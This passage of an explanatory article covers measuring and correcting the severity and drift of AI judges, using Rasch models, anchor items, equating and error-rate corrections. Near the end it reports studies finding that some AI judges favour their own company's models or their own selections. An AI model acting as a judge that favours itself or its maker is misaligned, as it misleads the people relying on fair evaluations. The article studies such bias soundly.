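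| All eight together | 1 per order | a judge that can handle eight | no | influence of order and of the other answers |
| One at a time, with a reference | 8 | an excellent answer to every prompt | only if references are equally good | penalizing answers that improve on the reference |
| One at a time, weighted score | 8, each a single token | access to probabilities | no better than before | decimals that reflect noise |

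Weighted scores are the easiest to try because the judge already produces the probabilities. Before relying on them, a developer can check whether trusted raters agree with how they order pairs that tied on whole-number scores. If the raters agree only about half the time, the decimal differences are noise, and the judge needs a better answer to compare with. For GRPO, that answer can come from the group or from a reference. A pass mark or a progress chart also needs a stable score level, and only the reference can help provide that.

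## Measuring a rater's severity and correcting for it

Suppose a judge's average score rises from 3.9 in March to 4.3 in June. In the simple rater model, a score depends only on the sum of the answer's quality and the judge's offset, so we can't tell from the scores alone how much of the rise comes from better answers and how much from a more lenient judge. Statisticians call this an identification problem.

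A judge's correlation with human scores doesn't measure its severity. If people score three answers 2, 3 and 4, a judge that scores them 3, 4 and 5 correlates perfectly with them but is a full point too generous. Comparing the two averages would reveal the extra point.

### Overlapping raters and anchor items

A developer can separate leniency from quality by keeping the March answers as anchor items and having the judge score them again in June. If the anchors' average has risen from 3.9 to 4.2, leniency accounts for 0.3 points of the 0.4-point rise in scores from March to June, and better answers account for the other 0.1. This assumes that the judge's standard moved equally for old and new answers.

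When there are several raters, developers can also compare their severity by having them score some of the same answers. If one rater averages 4.2 and another 3.8 on different answers, nobody can tell whether the first is more lenient. If they also scored 50 answers in common and the same gap appears there, the gap comes from the raters. Two raters who share no answers can be compared through a third who shares some with each. Where raters can't score the same answers, developers can assign answers at random, which makes average quality about the same for everyone.

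Complete overlap is cheap with model judges. The more than 110,000 model calls in Sunkavalli's audit of essay marking cost about $460.

### The many-facet Rasch model

Human raters usually overlap only in part, and their scores also depend on the criterion and on how they use the scale. The many-facet Rasch model estimates these influences together. It describes how likely a rater is to give a score of *k* instead of the score just below it:

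log(P(*k*) ÷ P(*k* − 1)) = θ − α − δ − τₖ

- θ is the quality of the answer.
- α is the severity of the rater.
- δ is the difficulty of the criterion, since a 5 for originality may be harder to earn than a 5 for grammar.
- τₖ is the threshold for moving from *k* − 1 to *k*.

All four share a scale on which one unit multiplies the odds of the higher score by about 2.7. The table applies the model to a good answer (θ = 2) and an excellent one (θ = 4), with a difficulty of zero and thresholds of −3, −1, 1 and 3.

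| Rater | Good answer, chance of a 5 | Good answer, average score | Excellent answer, chance of a 5 | Excellent answer, average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (α = 1) | 6% | 3.5 | 47% | 4.4 |
| Neutral (α = 0) | 21% | 4.0 | 72% | 4.7 |
| Lenient (α = −1) | 47% | 4.4 | 88% | 4.9 |

The severe rater's scores for the excellent answer have the same distribution as the lenient rater's scores for the good one, because θ − α is 3 in both cases. If each rater had seen only one of these answers, their scores could not show which answer was better. If both raters score both answers, their severities can be compared. For either answer, the lenient rater's odds of giving a 5 instead of a 4 are 7.4 times the severe rater's, but the gap between their average scores shrinks from 0.9 points for the good answer to 0.5 for the excellent one as the lenient rater's average approaches the maximum score.

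Software finds the quality and severity values that make the observed scores most probable. The scale also needs a zero point, because adding 1 to every quality and every severity would leave the predicted scores unchanged. Sunkavalli set the severity of the human scores to zero.

### What the model shows about AI judges

In that audit, severity ranged from −0.38 to 2.34, so for the same essay and criterion, the most lenient judge's odds of giving the higher of two neighboring scores were about 15 times the harshest judge's. The model fitted poorly in one respect, because each judge's five scores for an essay were more alike than it predicts. Sunkavalli therefore checked the result against plain averages, which put the judges in the same order.

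Severity accounted for 16.7% of the variation in scores. Another 14.3% came from judges disagreeing about particular essays, which no adjustment for overall severity can remove.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, measured the severity of model judges on a scale set by human ratings. They used 70 social media comments, each with more than 200 human ratings for features of hate speech such as insults and calls for violence. They fixed each comment's hatefulness at the human estimate, then estimated each model's severity on that scale. A more severe rater here is one with a higher threshold for judging a comment hateful. More capable models tended to be more severe, with a correlation of 0.52 between severity and a general index of capability across 33 models.

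When nine of the models set their own scale, they ranked a larger set of comments almost as people did, with a correlation of 0.916. But for dehumanization, violence and genocide, the thresholds between the five response options were out of order, so the options did not work as five successive steps. People had also had trouble with five options for genocide, and the collection's creators had reduced them to two. The thresholds for violence were out of order even though the models agreed strongly with one another about it, so high agreement does not guarantee that a scale works.

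In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted the severity model separately to human ratings of 1,600 news summaries and to ratings by 17 small open language models. The two sets of quality estimates had a correlation of 0.37, which rose to 0.69 for expert raters and the larger models. But the remaining errors, which a severity correction would not remove, had a correlation of only 0.09 for individual ratings. The language models were more erratic than people in rating a summary's consistency with its source, and less erratic in rating its coherence.

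### When severity changes over time

The basic model gives each rater one severity for the whole project. Extended versions allow α to change, which is how they represent leniency drift. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, add two other kinds of change. In simplified form:

log(P(*k*) ÷ P(*k* − 1)) = φₜ × (θ − α − δ − *c* × θₚᵣₑᵥᵢₒᵤₛ − τₖ)

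The number *c* measures how much the previous answer influences the current score. If *c* is positive, the rater is harsher after a strong answer. The number φₜ measures how sharply the rater distinguishes quality at time *t*, and it may fall as the rater tires. If φₜ halves, the two answers in the earlier example affect the odds as if they were one unit apart instead of two. The scores become less informative, but the rater doesn't necessarily become more lenient.

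These models require data on who gave each rating and in what order, which public preference datasets often do not record. If the answers are also changing, the models cannot identify a drift that all raters share without anchor items or a random order.

### Three ways to correct the scores

Once people have scored some of the same answers as the judge, the simplest correction is an offset. If the judge averages 500 on those answers and people average 600, the developer adds 100 points to each of the judge's scores.

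A linear correction can also change the spread:

corrected score = human average + slope × (judge's score − judge's average)

Classical linear equating uses the human standard deviation divided by the judge's as the slope, so the corrected scores are as spread out as the human ones. A least-squares line multiplies that slope by the correlation, which minimizes the average squared error but pulls scores towards the human mean. Suppose the judge's scores have a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the human scores have a mean of 600 and a standard deviation of 180, and the correlation is 0.5. An essay the judge scored 600 becomes 700 with an offset, 780 with classical equating and 690 with the least-squares line.

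Percentile matching, or equipercentile equating, gives an essay at the judge's 80th percentile the score at the human 80th percentile. It can correct for nonlinear differences between the two scales, which a linear adjustment can't, but it needs more data.

Sunkavalli used 100 essays as anchors and tested the corrections on essays not used to fit them. The table shows the typical (root mean square) error on the 1,000-point scale, averaged over the 12 judges. The last two columns show the share of all essays that one severe judge, Nova Lite, placed on the wrong side of a pass mark of 600.

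| Correction | Typical error | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 56% | 1% |
| Offset | 160 | 10% | 16% |
| Linear | 154 | 10% | 16% |
| Percentile matching | 178 | 14% | 14% |

An offset reduced the error to 167 with ten anchors and to 162 with 30. The difference between the offset and the linear correction could be due to chance.

Sunkavalli attributes the weaker result for percentile matching to overfitting, which means following accidents in the anchor sample. But the audit's other figures suggest a simpler explanation. The human scores had a standard deviation of about 180, and their correlation with the judges averaged 0.515:

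error of a least-squares line = 180 × √(1 − 0.515²) = 154

error after matching the human spread = 180 × √(2 − 2 × 0.515) = 177

Both results are almost identical to those in the table. The linear correction therefore seems to have been a least-squares line, and most of the extra error from percentile matching comes from restoring the full spread. Percentile matching does better at the pass mark, where its wrong passes and wrong failures cancel out, while the offset makes the pass rate six percentage points too high.

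No method made Nova Lite a good examiner. After the offset, it still misclassified 26% of essays. A typical error of 160 is only modestly better than the error of about 180 that would come from giving every essay the average human score. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) makes the same point about judges whose average ratings were off by as much as 1.41 points. Calibration removed that error, but so did predicting the same rating every time, so an accurate average is not evidence that a judge can tell good work from bad.

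Correcting for severity can also change which judge looks best. Llama 3.3 70B's average score was 30 points from the human average, and its typical error was 183 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 189 points too harsh on average, and its typical error was 243. Removing each judge's average offset reduces the typical error to √(183² − 30²) = 181 for Llama and √(243² − 189²) = 153 for Sonnet. Sonnet, the harshest of the 12 judges, is then the most accurate. Llama, the only lenient one, does no better than giving every essay the average score.

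### Correcting a pass rate for known errors

For a judge that accepts or rejects answers, an offset can be badly wrong. Lee, Zeng and colleagues, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones:

share accepted = 30% + 0.6 × true share correct

The judge gives a model that is right 50% of the time a score of 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time a score of 84%. It overrates weak models and underrates strong ones, and its score is accurate only for a model that is right 75% of the time. Subtracting the weak model's 10-point excess from the strong model's 84% would give 74%, which is further from the true 90% than the uncorrected score.

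The correction already described for coding agents subtracts the false-positive rate and divides by the Youden index, which here gives (84% − 30%) ÷ 0.6 = 90%. It needs a sample of answers that people have marked correct or incorrect. The proportion of correct answers in the sample can differ from that in the test data, because the developer calculates the judge's error rate separately for correct and incorrect answers. However, those error rates must be the same in the sample and the test data, and for coding agents they were not. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, which helps if length is why they differ.

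*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends reporting the Youden index for each model being compared, and treating a clear difference between the indices as a strong warning against using one correction for both models. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) likewise test their calibration on a small set of trusted labels for each new policy or setting.

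Human labels may be better used to estimate the pass rate directly than to correct a judge's estimate. Lee and colleagues calculated how accurate a judge must be for the corrected estimate to be more precise than one based on the same number of human labels alone. None of the judges they tested on Chatbot Arena data was accurate enough.

### Monitoring a judge with anchors

A correction works only while the judge's standard stays the same. In Sunkavalli's simulations of a school that switched from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, estimating a separate offset for each version from 100 anchor essays reduced the false decline in scores from 133 points to 0.1 on average. A single school could still expect an error of up to about 13 points.

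Detecting a change takes fewer essays than correcting for it. Sunkavalli simulated a monitor that rescored 20 essays with the new version and tested whether the average had moved. For four of the five updates, the monitor detected the shift in at least 86% of trials, and it raised false alarms in 4–6% of trials where nothing had changed. Detecting the remaining shift, of 19 points, took about 100 essays. If the change in an essay's score typically varies by 60 points around the average shift, the estimate of that average is uncertain by about 13 points with 20 essays (60 ÷ √20) and 6 points with 100.

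A monitor based on agreement with human scores was less sensitive. With 20 essays, it detected the 133-point shift in 77% of trials, and it could not show whether the judge had become harsher or more lenient.

Rescoring old items can still help if nobody set anchors aside in advance. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), the judge began to call more citations fabricated as the research went on. The researchers had a sample judged again to see whether the change affected some experimental conditions more than others. They found no difference, but with about 62 items in each group they could not rule one out.

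Anchors need checking too. Guerra and colleagues used answers known to be right or wrong to mark the two ends of their scale, and first tested whether the judges could tell them apart. The judges did much better when the prompt included the correct answer, so the researchers set the scale using ratings made that way. But the judges rated the experimental answers without seeing the correct answer, so their standard may have differed.

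Anchors at the top of the scale can't reveal leniency. If an unbiased rater used answers A to D from the opening section as anchors and then became 0.8 points more generous, C and D would score 5 both times, so they wouldn't show the change. A good set of anchors therefore includes plenty of middling work.

Fixed anchors also miss grading errors on new kinds of work. For example, unchanged judges accepted failed patches more often when the patches came from stronger coding agents. Developers need new human labels on current work to detect such errors.

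### What can be learned without human labels

Human labels are expensive, so it would help if we could recover the true ranking of models from judge scores alone. In *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) worked out when this is possible, assuming an unlimited supply of scores.

With two grades, such as correct and incorrect, a judge's grades can be used to rank models under mild conditions. The judge must have the same error rates for every model and must accept correct answers more often than incorrect ones. A model with a higher share of accepted answers is then better, though its true success rate remains unknown. Models can still be ranked if judges treat their own answers differently, provided there are at least two judges and four models.

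With three or more grades, these conditions are no longer enough. The table shows the scores of two imaginary models on a scale from 1 to 3, and two explanations that each fit the scores perfectly.

| Model | Share scoring 1, 2 and 3 | True average if the judge is accurate | True average if the judge gives a 3 to half of the answers that deserve a 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20%, 15%, 65% | 2.45 | 2.30 |
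| Y | 10%, 30%, 60% | 2.50 | 2.20 |

Model Y is better if the judge is accurate, but model X is better if the judge is lenient. In the lenient case, only half of model X's answers that deserved a 2 received one. Since 15% scored 2, 30% deserved a 2 and 50% deserved a 3. More scores from the same judge would not show whether it is accurate or lenient.

Vossler and colleagues suggest stating beliefs about the judge's errors explicitly and checking how much the ranking depends on those beliefs. Very large differences between models may hold under any reasonable assumption. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) reports that a small number of human labels brought model judges closer to human raters.

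The same problem affects corrections for particular biases. If a judge scores longer answers higher, it may be biased towards length, or the longer answers may be better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that researchers can't tell which is true from the judge's scores alone, so the size of the correction comes from their assumptions. Order effects are an exception, because researchers can swap the same two answers and compare the results.

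Another method uses averages to remove offsets. *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (2026) measures how far a judge's scores in one language differ from what the averages for that judge and that language would predict, then subtracts the difference. The paper warns against doing this automatically, because a judge may be more competent in one language than in another.

### What no correction can restore

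Subtracting an offset can't separate answers that are tied because of the cap. For the rater who is 0.8 points too lenient, it only moves the tie between answers B, C and D from 5 to 4.2. A linear correction or percentile matching can't break the tie either, because any rule that uses only the score gives equal scores the same corrected score.

More elaborate methods have the same limit. For scales with more than two grades, Lee and colleagues replace the two error rates with a table showing how often work of each true grade receives each score. Correcting for errors requires inverting this table, which is impossible if a judge gives a 5 to everything that deserves a 4 or a 5, because the two grades then have identical entries. The Rasch model has trouble estimating the quality of an answer that receives a 5 from every rater, because raising the estimate always improves the fit.

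A Tobit model can sometimes estimate what the average of a group of scores would be without a cap. It treats a 5 as "5 or better" and assumes that the uncapped scores follow a bell curve. Suppose the uncapped scores average 5, with a standard deviation of 1, so half of the answers reach the cap. If every answer then improves by one point, the share at the cap rises to 84%, but the average capped score rises only from 4.60 to 4.92. The model can infer the full one-point improvement from the pattern of capped scores if the bell curve assumption holds.

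*The As-If Machine* (2026) used this method in experiments on whether personalized AI scenarios change people's attitudes to policy. In one study, the scenarios raised the share of people at the top of the scale by 7.0 to 11.2 percentage points, and the Tobit estimates of the effect were larger than the ordinary ones. In another, almost nobody was at the top of the scale on the main question, and the two estimates were nearly the same (0.13 and 0.12). Even a correct Tobit model describes only the group, so it doesn't show which of two answers that both scored 5 is better.

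### How a cap can create a false bias

A cap can also make a fair judge look biased. One common test for favoritism is difference-in-differences. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of AI companions, takes a judge's score for each conversation and subtracts the other judges' average. It then compares the result for models from the judge's own company with the result for models unrelated to any of the judges. This removes a constant offset in the judge's scores and allows for one group of models being better than the other. But it works only if the offset changes both groups' scores equally, which a cap prevents.

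Suppose a judge treats every model alike. Its own company's models have a true quality of 5.2, other models have a true quality of 4.0, and the maximum score is 5. The other judges have no offset, so they give the two groups 5.0 and 4.0.

| Judge's offset | Own company: judge − others | Other models: judge − others | Apparent favoritism |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 4.6 − 5.0 = −0.4 | 3.4 − 4.0 = −0.6 | +0.2 |
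| 0 | 5.0 − 5.0 = 0 | 4.0 − 4.0 = 0 | 0 |
| +0.6 | 5.0 − 5.0 = 0 | 4.6 − 4.0 = +0.6 | −0.6 |

The severe judge seems to favor its own company and the lenient one seems biased against it, although neither treats the two groups differently. The cap can also hide real favoritism. If the lenient judge added another 0.3 points to its own company's models, their scores would stay at 5.0 and the result would still be −0.6.

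*CompanionBench* found that GPT-5.1 favored models from its own company by 0.169 points in English and 0.263 in Chinese, even excluding its scores for itself. This may be real favoritism. The share of conversations that reached the top score, for each judge and group of models, would help show whether the cap on scores contributed.

A bounded scale can cause this problem even before scores reach the top. If a judge becomes more lenient and its odds of passing any answer are multiplied by 2.7, a group with a 50% pass rate rises to 73%, while one with a 95% pass rate rises only to 98%. The difference-in-differences is 20 percentage points, although the judge's standard changed equally for both groups. *Difference in Differences, Ratio in Ratios, and Ratio in Odds Ratios* (Lee and Lee, 2025) reviews methods that compare ratios or odds instead. For scales with several grades, *Difference-in-Differences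 for Ordinal Outcomes* (2020) estimates the change in the probability of each grade instead of treating the gaps between grades as numerical distances.

*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) describes a related error in audits of how models respond to combinations of identities, such as a person's gender and sexuality. One method flagged effects specific to the combination in nearly every item of simulated data that had none. Each identity shifted the answer a little on its own, and that was enough to push it into another category.

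Ceiling effects do not explain every suspected bias. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested whether texts near the top of the scale accounted for the harsher scores that followed a failed earlier attempt. Scores for texts away from the top still fell by an average of 0.23 points.

Evidence on self-preference is mixed. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), judges seemed to prefer their own selections until the researchers accounted for quality and excluded two judges that gave inflated scores and barely distinguished good work from bad. But *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how a judge and a panel of outside judges ranked the same medical answers, and found self-preference even after accounting for generous scoring.
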